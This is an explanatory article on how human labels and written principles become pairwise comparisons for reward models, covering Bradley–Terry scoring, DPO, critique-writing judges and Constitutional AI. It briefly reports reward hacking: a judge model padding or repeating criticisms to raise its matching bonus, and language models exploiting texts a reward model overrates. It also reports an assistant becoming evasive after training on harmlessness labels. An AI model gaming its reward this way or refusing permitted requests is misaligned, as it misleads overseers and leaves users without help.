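# Reward modelling from stated preferences: how labels and written principles become comparisons of model outputs

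## Preference relations, weak orderings and what people actually state

Reward modelling is a method of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on what people say they want from them. People state these preferences mainly by labelling one of two answers as better or by describing in writing what a good answer is like in general. Developers turn both kinds of statement into comparisons between pairs of answers, use the comparisons to produce a ranking or a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. The model that gives the scores is called the reward model. Much of the vocabulary comes from economics and the logic of preference, where words like "indifference" and "ordering" have exact definitions.

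Suppose a user asks a factual question and a language model produces four answers. Answer a is correct and 40 words long, b is correct and 120 words long, c is wrong and 30 words long, and d is correct and 40 words long but worded differently from a. What would a developer have to know to put the four in order?

She would have to know that correct answers are better than wrong ones and that brevity never makes up for an error, which puts c at the bottom. She would also have to know whether readers want 40 words or 120, which isn't obvious because some people like the fuller explanation. And she would have to know whether anything else counts, because a and d are equally good if only correctness and length matter, but may not be if tone matters too. She can't learn any of this from the four answers, so people have to tell her.

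### Comparing every pair

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as her replies to a questionnaire that asks her to compare every pair of options. For each pair, she replies that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or regards them as equally desirable. Four options make six pairs, so she answers six questions. Her replies to all the questions together form her preference relation. She doesn't need to have such a questionnaire in mind, because the replies are those she would give if she had to. The relation doesn't record how strongly she prefers an option, so "I like a much better than b" and "I slightly prefer a to b" count as the same reply.

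Economists record preferences with one relation, x ≽ y, which means that x is at least as good as y. For any two options, x ≽ y and y ≽ x can each be true or false, so there are four possible cases.

| x ≽ y | y ≽ x | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x, written x ≻ y | a over b, for someone who likes correct answers short |
| no | yes | strict preference for y, written y ≻ x | the same pair, for someone who wants the longer explanation |
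| yes | yes | indifference, written x ∼ y | a and d, for someone who cares only about correctness and length |
| no | no | incomparability | a and c, for someone who cannot weigh correctness against brevity |

The three-reply questionnaire has no reply for incomparability, in which neither option is preferred and the two are not equally good either. Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the person declines to call either option better. A test for telling them apart goes back to the philosopher Sören Halldén, who distinguished two senses of "equally good" in 1957 (*Preference Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). Two things are equally good in the weaker sense if neither is better, and in the stronger sense if they also compare in the same way with everything else.

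A person might rank one answer at least as high as another only if it is at least as good on both correctness and length. She prefers a to b, since both are correct and a is shorter. She cannot rank either of them against c, which is shorter but less correct. Answers a and d pass Halldén's stronger test because she prefers both to b and can compare neither with c. Answers a and c fail it because she prefers a to b but does not prefer c to b. She is therefore indifferent between a and d, while a and c are incomparable for her, although she would say "neither is better" of both pairs.

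A preference relation is complete if it has no incomparable pairs. Economists and decision theorists mostly take completeness for granted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some come from ignorance. A labeller who does not know a relevant fact cannot yet compare a with c, and looking it up will settle the comparison in only one way. In other cases the labeller has not decided, for example, whether the explanation in b is worth 80 extra words, and could settle it either way. And sometimes she can find no common basis for comparing the options. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. More time or a reference book helps with ignorance but does little for this last kind of gap.

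How complete a developer's ranking must be depends on what she uses it for. If she only has to display one answer, she can pick a or d and leave the rest unranked. For training, she also wants to know that b is better than c, because a half-trained model will produce many answers like these.

Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c must therefore prefer a to c. Transitivity also applies to ties, so if a ∼ d and a ≻ b, then d ≻ b. This reduces the number of comparisons the developer has to ask for. From the replies a ∼ d, a ≻ b and b ≻ c, she can infer the other three, a ≻ c, d ≻ b and d ≻ c. A person violates transitivity if she prefers a to b because a is shorter, b to c because b is more correct, and c to a because c is shorter still. People do sometimes produce such cycles.

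Osborne and Rubinstein reserve the term "preference relation" for records that are complete and transitive. The wider sense, which allows gaps and cycles, is more useful for reward modelling, where it is an open question whether people's judgements meet both conditions.

### Rankings with ties

A relation that is both complete and transitive is called a weak ordering. It ranks the options from best to worst and allows ties. Assuming that preferences take this form is a strong assumption, because most possible sets of replies don't. Comparing four answers in pairs takes six questions, and with three possible replies to each, there are 3⁶ = 729 different completed questionnaires, of which only 75 are weak orderings.

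The rule "correct first, then shorter" produces one of the 75 weak orderings. Output c is the only incorrect one, so it ranks last. Among the other three, b is longer than a and d, which are the same length. The rule therefore ties a and d at the top, followed by b and then c.

Economists call a rule of this kind lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. It gives a weak ordering for any number of answers. The ordering is complete because any two answers can be compared on correctness and, if they tie, on length. To show that it is transitive, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z.

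- If x beats y on correctness, then x also beats z on correctness, because y does at least as well as z there.
- If x and y are level on correctness, x is no longer than y. Then either y beats z on correctness, in which case x does too, or all three are level and x is no longer than z.

In each case x ≽ z. The argument holds whichever feature comes first. "Shorter first, then correct" is also a weak ordering, with c at the top, then a and d, then b. Completeness and transitivity only require a ranking to be consistent, so a weak ordering can still be a terrible rule, as this one would be for a factual question.

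### Why a ranking and a score come to the same thing

A reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and treating higher scores as better produces a weak ordering. Any two answers can be compared because any two numbers can, and the comparisons are transitive because "greater than or equal to" is transitive.

Osborne and Rubinstein also construct a score from a ranking. They give 1 to the answers that are worst or tied for worst, set those aside, give 2 to the worst of those that remain, and continue until no answers are left. In the example c gets 1, b gets 2, and a and d get 3. Each step has a worst answer to find because, by transitivity, moving repeatedly from one answer to a worse one can never return to an earlier answer, so on a finite set the search has to end. On a finite set, then, every weak ordering has a score that represents it, and every score yields a weak ordering.

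The equivalence fails if either property is missing. With a cycle, a's score would have to exceed b's, b's exceed c's, and c's exceed a's, which is impossible. With incomparable answers, any scores still imply a comparison between them. For the person who cannot weigh correctness against brevity, a developer can choose scores that correctly put a above b, but any score for c will put it above a, below a or level with a, and the person never made any of those judgements.

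The restriction to finite sets is mild for language models, since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length, but it matters for a continuous range of options. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of points in a square, ranked by one coordinate with ties broken by the other. No numerical score can represent this ranking, because each value of the first coordinate would need its own interval of the number line, and there are too many values for the intervals not to overlap.

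"Correct first, then shorter" can be expressed as a simple formula that gives 1,000 points for being correct and subtracts one point per word. Answers a and d get 960, b gets 880 and c gets −30. The formula represents the rule as long as no answer is longer than 1,000 words. A correct answer of 1,200 words would get −200 and fall below c, even though the rule places every correct answer above every incorrect one. A sum of points can represent a strict priority within limits, and whoever uses it needs to know those limits.

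The two sets of scores, 3, 2, 1 and 960, 880, −30, represent the same ranking, as would 10, 2, 1 or any other three numbers in the same order. Only the order of the scores has meaning, so we can't conclude from 960, 880 and −30 that b is nearly as good as a or vastly better than c.

The gaps between scores matter in training because reinforcement learning, the usual way of training against a reward model, raises the average score of a language model's answers. Suppose one model always gives b, and another gives a half the time and c half the time. If a, b and c score 3, 2 and 1, both models average 2. If the scores are 960, 880 and −30, the first model averages 880 and the second 465. If they are 10, 2 and 1, the first averages 2 and the second 5.5. The same ranking is therefore consistent with three different verdicts on which model is better, and the person who gave the ranking has not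 endorsed any of them.

Measuring how much better one output is than another takes more information than a ranking contains. The classic method uses people's comparisons of gambles, such as b for certain against an even chance of a or c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models from human feedback that essentially none of the method's conditions hold for the people who supply the feedback. Developers mostly rely instead on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

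### What people state

Developers have individual preference statements, such as "a is better than b", but never anyone's full preference relation. These statements take several forms, which differ in how many answers they cover.

| Form | Example | Answers covered | Comparisons among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise label | "a is better than b" | two | one |
| Rating | "b: 4 out of 5" | one | none alone; all six once each answer has a rating |
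| Thumbs up or down | thumbs down for c | one | none alone; three if a, b and d get thumbs up |
| Written reason | "a is better than b, because b repeats itself" | two, and perhaps others that repeat themselves | one, with a ground that may carry over |
| Principle | "Prefer the shorter of two correct answers" | every pair of correct answers to any prompt | two: a over b and d over b |
| Rubric | "Correct: 5 points. Under 60 words: 2 points" | every answer to this prompt | all six |

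A principle is a general statement about what makes an answer better, meant to apply to many prompts (users' questions or requests). A rubric is a list of criteria, usually for one prompt. The rubric in the table gives a and d 7 points, b 5 and c 2, which produces the same ranking as before. The principle in the table applies to far more prompts than the other entries, but it doesn't rank c because c is not correct. A second principle would have to cover wrong answers.

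The response options on a labelling form affect which preferences are recorded. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie, which the developer Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. A labeller who compares a with d on the eight-point scale has to favour one, so the record will contain a preference that she does not have. If the form has a tie button, the record will look the same whether people press it because two answers are equally good, because they cannot weigh one against the other, or because they have not checked the facts.

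Labels also omit the annotator's reason for a preference. In one of Lambert's illustrations, an annotator compares the answer "Paris" with a longer one that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and prefers the longer one. A written reason would show whether the annotator preferred it for the length, the history or the landmark. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want feedback to be natural to give, informative, and usable for training. They thought at the time that comments in an open text box met the first two conditions but not the third. They suggested having a language model convert the comments into formal comparisons, possibly with gaps.

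### A label is a statement too

Labels and written principles are both stated preferences. They express what a person says she prefers, as opposed to what she chooses when the choice has consequences for her. Clicking on one of two answers looks like choosing, but the labeller did not ask the question and will not act on the answer, so if she picks c, the wrong fact affects a later user instead of her.

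Economists have long argued over a similar distinction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists have not followed him. Osborne and Rubinstein treat a preference as an attitude that a person can have outside any choice, for instance towards works of art in a museum she will never visit. A labeller's attitude to a and b is similar. It may be sincere and still differ from what she would pick if she needed the fact.

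Labellers may not be reporting their own preferences. Conitzer and colleagues write that developers ask people to select the outputs that best meet given criteria, such as being helpful or unbiased, and then call the results preferences. They ask how these judgements relate to people's actual preferences. Lambert lists related open questions, including whether labels from paid work transfer to end users and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. The instructions that OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contained pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Labels, too, are therefore often based on written principles, which a person interprets and applies.

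Some labels come closer to real choices. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and let them pick one, so the label at least comes from the person who asked the question.

### From statement to trained model

The common pipeline has four steps.

1. A person makes a statement in one of the forms above.
2. The developer turns it into pairwise judgements, verdicts that one output is better, that the other is, or that they tie. A pairwise label already is one. From ratings she can pair a high-rated answer with a low-rated one. Where an answer key exists, a program can mark correct answers as better than wrong ones, which would take care of every pair with c. For written principles she can use a judge model, a language model that receives the prompt, the principles and two answers and gives a verdict; constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, works in this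 way.
3. She turns the judgements into an ordering or a score, usually by fitting a reward model whose scores agree with the judgements as closely as possible.
4. She trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs.

The third step makes the largest assumption. Conitzer and colleagues note that methods of this type assume the judgements reflect a true reward function, apart from noise. Since scores are equivalent to weak orderings, this means assuming that a weak ordering underlies the judgements and that any gap or cycle in the data is error. The second step also loses information. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice reduces the comparisons to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. Such a pair cannot record the tie between a and d, or that one answer was "much better".

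Developers have built three approaches on this pipeline. In the oldest, they collect many labelled comparisons and fit a reward model that scores outputs. Nobody has to write down a rule like "correct first", but the reward model has to learn it from the comparisons. In the second, a judge model applies a constitution, a written set of principles, to pairs of outputs. In the third, a judge checks each criterion in a rubric separately, and a composition rule, such as adding up points, combines the verdicts into one judgement.

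People who favour preference relations, weak orderings or statements disagree on four questions. The first is whether a statement such as "correct first, then shorter" is still simpler than the preference relation it stands for once someone has added all the exceptions it would need in real use. The second is whether people's judgements form a weak ordering or the fitted score imposes one. The third is what to do when principles conflict, or when one person prefers the 40 words of a and another the 120 words of b. The fourth is whether people who say they prefer a would still choose it if they had to rely on the answer themselves.

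## The case for labelled comparisons and a fitted score

In the oldest of the three approaches, people only have to pick the better of two answers. They don't have to write an answer, state a rule or give scores.

Zhao (2026) argues in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that comparing answers is easier than scoring them. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident that it beats another. Lambert likewise argues that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Neither cites a study. It is plausible that comparing is easier for short answers, but this is less obvious for long technical ones, where the rater has to check two texts instead of one.

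Comparisons also don't require labellers to share a scale. Suppose a generous labeller marks output a at 5 and output b at 4, while a strict one marks them at 4 and 3. If the developer pools these marks, the generous labeller's b looks as good as the strict labeller's a, although both people prefer a to b. Pairwise labels record only that shared preference, because anything that raises or lowers all of a person's marks by the same amount doesn't affect her comparisons.

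The strongest argument against written rules is that people can judge things they can't describe. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model, and asks which is better. Most readers can pick one, but few could write a rule that would pick the same poem and also choose well among other poems. A label reflects whatever influenced the labeller's choice, including things she didn't notice.

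Labels are still expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for several batches of human data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of turning comparisons into scores in 1952. Give each answer a positive number u, its strength, and assume that people choose each of two answers with a probability proportional to its strength:

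P(a over b) = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

If a has strength 3 and b has strength 1, people choose a three times in four. Now let the score r be the logarithm of the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by u(a) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 1/2, a gap of log 3 gives 3/4, and a very large gap gives a probability close to 1. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

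Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the same formula from assumptions about the labellers. They assume that each answer has one true score, that each labeller perceives it with some bias, and that she always picks the answer that looks better to her. The only randomness is therefore in who does the labelling. If the difference between a labeller's biases towards the two answers follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution would give a slightly different formula, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

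In this derivation, the formula treats disagreement as deviation from a true score that everybody shares, even when one reader in four prefers the 120-word output b every time.

The developer fits the scores by finding those that make the observed labels most probable. Suppose four people compare a with b and three choose a. If p is the probability that a wins, the probability of these labels is p³(1 − p), which is largest at p = 3/4. The score gap is then log(p/(1 − p)) = log 3, or about 1.10.

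With many pairs, she multiplies the probabilities of all the choices people made. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The result is the usual training loss for a reward model:

loss = −average of log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

At a gap of log 3, the loss is −log(3/4), about 0.29, for a label favouring a, and −log(1/4), about 1.39, for a label favouring b. Each label also pushes the gap in its own direction, with a force equal to the probability that the formula gave to the opposite choice. The three labels for a each push the gap up by 1/4, and the one label for b pushes it down by 3/4, so the forces cancel.

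### The comparison nobody made

Now suppose ten people compare b with c, and nine choose b because c is wrong. The gap between the scores of b and c is log 9, about 2.20. If the developer sets the score of c to 0, b gets log 9 and a gets log 9 + log 3 = log 27, about 3.30.

| Pair | Labels | Score gap | Predicted share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 of 4 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3/4 |
| b over c | 9 of 10 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 | 9/10 |
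| a over c | none | log 27 ≈ 3.30 | 27/28, about 96% |

Nobody compared a with c, so the figure of 27/28 comes entirely from the assumption that each answer has a score and that gaps between scores add up. A complete ordering of three answers takes three verdicts. People gave two, and the third was calculated from the formula. This is very useful because a developer can't collect labels for every pair. But part of the ordering is then the developer's assumption, and it would look the same if the assumption were false.

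She could test it by asking ten people to compare a with c. If a won only six times, no three scores would reproduce all three frequencies, because the gaps between a and b and between b and c determine the gap between a and c. The fitted scores would only approximate the frequencies, but they would still give a ranking. If every pair has the same number of labels, that ranking follows the total number of wins, as in the Borda count voting rule. Statisticians have extended the formula to allow for ties or cycles, which the plain version cannot represent.

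The gaps between scores carry information that a ranking lacks. The gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b because people disagreed less about c. But the gaps measure how much labellers agree, which can differ from how much the difference matters. If all ten labellers found c only slightly worse than b, all ten labels would favour b, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite, since every increase in the gap makes the labels a little more probable.

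The labels determine the scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 103.30, 102.20 and 100 fit the labels as well as 3.30, 2.20 and 0, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Zhao proves that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt and y the answer, changes no probability, because c(x) cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt are compared. So a score of 3.30 on one question and 1.50 on another doesn't show that the first answer is better, and a score of zero doesn't mean "acceptable". Zhao therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen and on the behaviour it produces, and not interpreting the raw scores.

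### How the score became a training target

Paul Christiano and colleagues brought this method into modern reinforcement learning in 2017, for tasks where a reward function is hard to write by hand. OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised it for language models in 2022. Its developers trained a language model on good example answers before fitting a reward model and starting reinforcement learning.

The last step doesn't simply maximise the score, since a language model can find odd texts that the reward model overrates. The developer subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts away from the one she started with, called the reference model. A number β sets the price of drifting. Zhao proves that the best possible result has a simple form:

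new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the reference model gives a, b and c equally often and β is 1. With the fitted scores, the new probabilities are in the ratio 27 : 9 : 1, so the trained model gives a 73% of the time, b 24% and c 3%. Adding 100 to every score multiplies all three terms by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

In 2023 Rafail Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula. If a trained model is optimal for some score, that score can be computed from how much the model has raised or lowered each answer's probability, up to an unknown term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison for the same reason that c(x) does. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on the pairs. DPO needs no separate reward model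 but still assumes that a score underlies the labels.

### One label per answer

The worked example had 14 labels for two pairs, far more than developers usually have. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, which had over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In a reward modelling dataset, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, so 10,000 answers come with 5,000 labels. Estimating a separate score for each of N answers from random comparisons takes at least a constant multiple of N log N labels, and N log N is about 92,000 for 10,000 answers.

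The arithmetic of the previous example does not work when each answer has only one label. A single label preferring a to b is one win out of one, which gives an infinite gap, and nothing connects this pair to any other.

The method still works because a reward model doesn't estimate each score separately. It computes the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so similar texts get similar scores. Answer d gets a score close to a's even though nobody labelled d. Labels on other questions, where correct answers beat wrong ones, help the model rank c last here.

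Sun and colleagues prove that this can work. As labels accumulate, a neural network trained on the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true score gaps more and more closely, provided that four conditions hold:

- A true score exists and varies smoothly with the embedding.
- Labellers choose as the formula predicts.
- Few of the pairs are so lopsided that nearly everyone makes the same choice.
- Training comes close to the best fit the network can achieve.

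The proof gives little guidance on how many labels are enough. The main factor in the error bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k + d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the length of the embedding, and k is a number that is larger for smoother scores and closer pairs. With k = 4 and d = 2,000, doubling the number of labels reduces this factor by about 0.14%. In practice, the error may fall much faster, since real scores probably depend on far fewer than 2,000 features. The proof also can't show that people's judgements have a true score behind them, because it assumes one.

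### Getting only the order right

A developer may not need the gaps at all. Sun and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, order consistency, which a reward model meets if it ranks every pair the way the true score does. In symbols, with r̂ for the fitted score and r for the true one,

(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) × (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) > 0

for any two answers whose true scores differ. The assumption about labellers is weaker too. They must be right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger, but their errors needn't follow the logistic curve.

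Their formal guarantee applies only if the fitted model agrees with more than 85% of the labels, and no model can do that if labellers get a quarter of the pairs wrong.

Whether order is enough depends on how the developer uses the scores. If she generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N sampling, only the order matters. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the gaps between scores also matter. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 rank a, b and c as the fitted scores do, but in the formula above they make the trained model give the wrong answer c 9% of the time instead of 3%.

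Order consistency allows simpler methods. Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the other answer, and used the classifier's confidence as the score. They compared this with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of prompts, for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally did better and was more robust to mistaken labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

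The labels in these experiments were simulated. Existing reward models supplied the "true" scores, and the researchers added errors that followed the logistic curve. The labels therefore met the Bradley–Terry assumptions, yet the classifier still performed better at most noise levels. This is good evidence that the usual loss isn't the only workable one, but it doesn't show whether human labellers behave as either method assumes.

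The same caution applies to another of their results. The mathematics doesn't require both answers to respond to the same prompt, and comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models. The improvement was largest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, as randomly drawn pairs usually were. Such comparisons would also link the constants that can otherwise differ arbitrarily between prompts. But although a reward model can compare any two scores, it is much less clear what a person would mean by calling an answer about geography better than an answer about cooking.

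### Reward models that write before they judge

More labels of the same kind won't supply the reasons behind them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a fitted score may reward detail and politeness even where they don't matter. They argue that on mathematical questions, a scoring model that can't check the result judges a solution by how thorough it looks. Such a model could put b above a because b is longer, and a long wrong answer above both.

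A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and two answers, writes a critique of them, and then gives a verdict. Developers commonly train it by reinforcement learning on ordinary human labels, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The critique lets the model work out what matters for this prompt before it chooses.

A verdict has only two possible values, so a judge model that guesses is right half the time, whereas a model solving a mathematical problem rarely reaches the correct number through bad reasoning. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one, but calls both factually correct and praises the winner for its structure, while the human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. Training on the verdict alone rewards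 this critique as much as a sound one.

To measure how common this is, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human labels with written reasons. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points didn't match the human ones. Critiques were flawed in 26.10% of correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging. On a set of mathematical problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

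These percentages depend on matching done by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked the matching methods on a small sample of 49 critiques that they had marked by hand. Gemini agreed with them on 45 when it compared each critique to a human one, but on only 36 when asked directly whether the critique was right. The measure may overstate the problem, because a judge that gives a good reason the human didn't think of counts as flawed.

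### Human critiques as a training signal

Wang and colleagues then made the match with human critiques part of the reward. During training, a judge gets

- −1 if its output doesn't follow the required format
- 0 if its verdict is wrong, whatever the critique
- 1 if its verdict is right, plus a bonus of up to 1 if its main points match the human critique well enough

F1, the matching score, depends on both how many of the human's points the judge found and how many of the judge's points the human shared. An earlier version counted only the human's points that the judge found, so the judge learned to keep adding criticisms until it included the right ones. Even with F1, the judge learned during long training to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition.

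Human critiques were available for 36,255 of the roughly 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus. This model was trained on the pairs with critiques and updated as the judge changed. Without it, applying the bonus to only some pairs gave worse results than using no bonus.

The cleanest test compares two 7-billion-parameter judges that differ only in whether they were trained with the bonus. Their accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, was 61.6% without it and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven individual results average 63.4%.) A 32-billion-parameter judge trained with the bonus reached 73.0%, against 70.4% for the better of two rival judges built on the same base model and trained on verdicts alone.

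The plain fitted score remains competitive despite these gains. Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model that outputs only a number, averaged 68.7% on the same benchmarks, well above the 7-billion-parameter judge that writes critiques. Writing critiques helped more in larger models. The 32-billion-parameter judge narrowly beat a 70-billion-parameter scoring model, which reached 71.8%. The models also differ in training data, so size and method don't fully explain the differences in their scores.

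The bonus made a larger difference when Wang and colleagues trained a language model against each of the two 7-billion-parameter judges. Four other language models then compared the outputs. The model trained with the critique-based judge won 52% of the comparisons, lost 39% and tied the rest, and it wrote shorter answers. Its margin ranged from 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on which of the four models did the comparing.

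Programming problems allow an objective comparison of the judges, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The base model solved 77.1% of the problems. When the verdict-only judge picked the best of eight attempts, the share solved fell to 75.0%, slightly worse than picking an attempt at random. With the critique-trained judge, it rose to 86.0%.

Wang and colleagues warn that the critiques in HelpSteer3 may not apply to groups with different preferences. The method also loses part of the appeal of labels, because people have to put their reasons into words. Each pair of answers also needs its own critique.

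## The case for written principles applied by a model

Writing a critique for every pair of answers takes a lot of work, and many of the critiques would repeat the same points. A developer can instead write each point once, as a principle, and have a judge model apply it to any number of pairs. For the factual question, she could write "Choose the correct response, or the shorter one if both are correct." This states the rule "correct first, then shorter" as an instruction, and it applies just as well to other factual questions.

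In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to train a harmless assistant. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, and a language model used them to produce all the harmlessness labels, for 182,831 pairs of answers.

Principles are also easier to read than labels. Bai and colleagues point out that reward modelling usually takes tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can work out their combined effect, even when the developer publishes them. A list of sixteen principles fits on a page. A user who thinks a chatbot's answers are too short can't trace the problem to a single label, but she may find a principle that caused it and argue against that principle.

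The same researchers had already learned how hard labels are to change. In earlier work, they had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two answers. An evasive answer like "I can't answer that" is completely harmless, so crowdworkers often chose such answers, and the assistant trained on these labels became evasive. The researchers later decided they preferred refusals that gave reasons, but the old labels still favoured evasion. When the assistant trained on principles was too accusatory, they rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

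Written principles may not need to describe qualities that people can judge but not put into words, such as what makes one poem better than another, because the judge model has learned a great deal about language and people from its training. Under one of the 16 principles, the judge model picks the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The principle doesn't define any of these words, so the judge has to use what it already knows about their meaning. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares such models to judges in court, who also have to apply general language to cases that its writers did not foresee. The judge model's knowledge allows the principles to be short, but it also means that much of what decides a comparison is in the model rather than in the written principles.

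Bai and colleagues add that a developer can't avoid choosing principles. If she doesn't write them down, they remain hidden in the system. The number she needs depends on how much control she wants. According to *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions, Kundu and colleagues used a few general principles about the good of humanity to train fairly harmless assistants, but more specific principles gave them finer control.

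### How a principle becomes a label

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful, gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and had it criticise and rewrite its own replies. They then trained a new model on the rewritten replies, without using any comparisons. The comparison stage starts from this model and has six steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
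2. A program draws one of the 16 principles at random.
3. A judge model receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), as a multiple-choice question. A few solved examples come first.
4. The developer reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as its reply and rescales them to add up to 1. The result is called a soft label.
5. She trains a reward model on the soft labels. Bai and colleagues mixed in 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so only the harmlessness labels came from a model.
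6. She trains the language model against the reward model, as with human labels.

Suppose that the judge compares a, as option (A), with b, as option (B), and that the logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.5 and −1.5. The probabilities themselves are e^−0.5 ≈ 0.607 and e^−1.5 ≈ 0.223. The remaining 0.17 belongs to other possible replies, which the developer ignores. The soft label for a is then

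0.607 / (0.607 + 0.223) ≈ 0.73

The label depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which take the place of scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Here the difference is 1, so the label is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the developer fits a reward model to this label alone, the best gap between the scores of a and b is also 1. With a hard label, which records only that a won, the best gap would again be infinite. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones.

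A soft label of 0.73 is one model's confidence that a is the better answer, not the share of people who prefer it, so the fitted gap reflects how sure the judge is. Bai and colleagues tested their judge on 438 comparisons for which they had already chosen the better answer. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave 73% were the better ones roughly 73% of the time.

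The judge was more accurate when it reasoned in writing before choosing. But its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore clipped the labels to the range 0.4 to 0.6. A label of 0.99 becomes 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Limiting the labels this way keeps the information about which answer won but little else. It also produces labels that no set of scores can fit exactly. If the judge is sure that a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, all three labels are 0.6. The score gaps between a and b and between b and c then add up to 0.81, but the label for a and c requires a gap of 0.41.

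### Ties and the order of the options

The multiple-choice question has no option for a tie between a and d. This is harmless if the judge gives each of them a probability of 0.5 and the developer keeps the probabilities, because a label of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of zero between their rewards. If she keeps only the winner, the label records a false preference, as happens on the eight-point scale, which also has no option for a tie.

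Judge models also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found this bias especially in smaller models. They had the model judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The invented numbers below show the effect for a judge that gives the first option a 60% probability when the answers are otherwise equal.

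| Comparison | Label for a, shown first | Label for a, shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d, no preference | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| a and d, keeping only the winner | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| a and d, judge likes the wording of a | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| a and b, label of 0.73 without the position effect | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Averaging the judge's results over both orders restores the tie between a and d and makes the label for a and b nearly correct. It doesn't remove the judge's bias toward the wording of a, because the wording stays with the answer in either order. An average of 0.5 is as ambiguous as pressing the tie button, and it can also come from a judge that confidently picked whichever answer came first both times. The developer can detect that case by checking the two results before averaging them.

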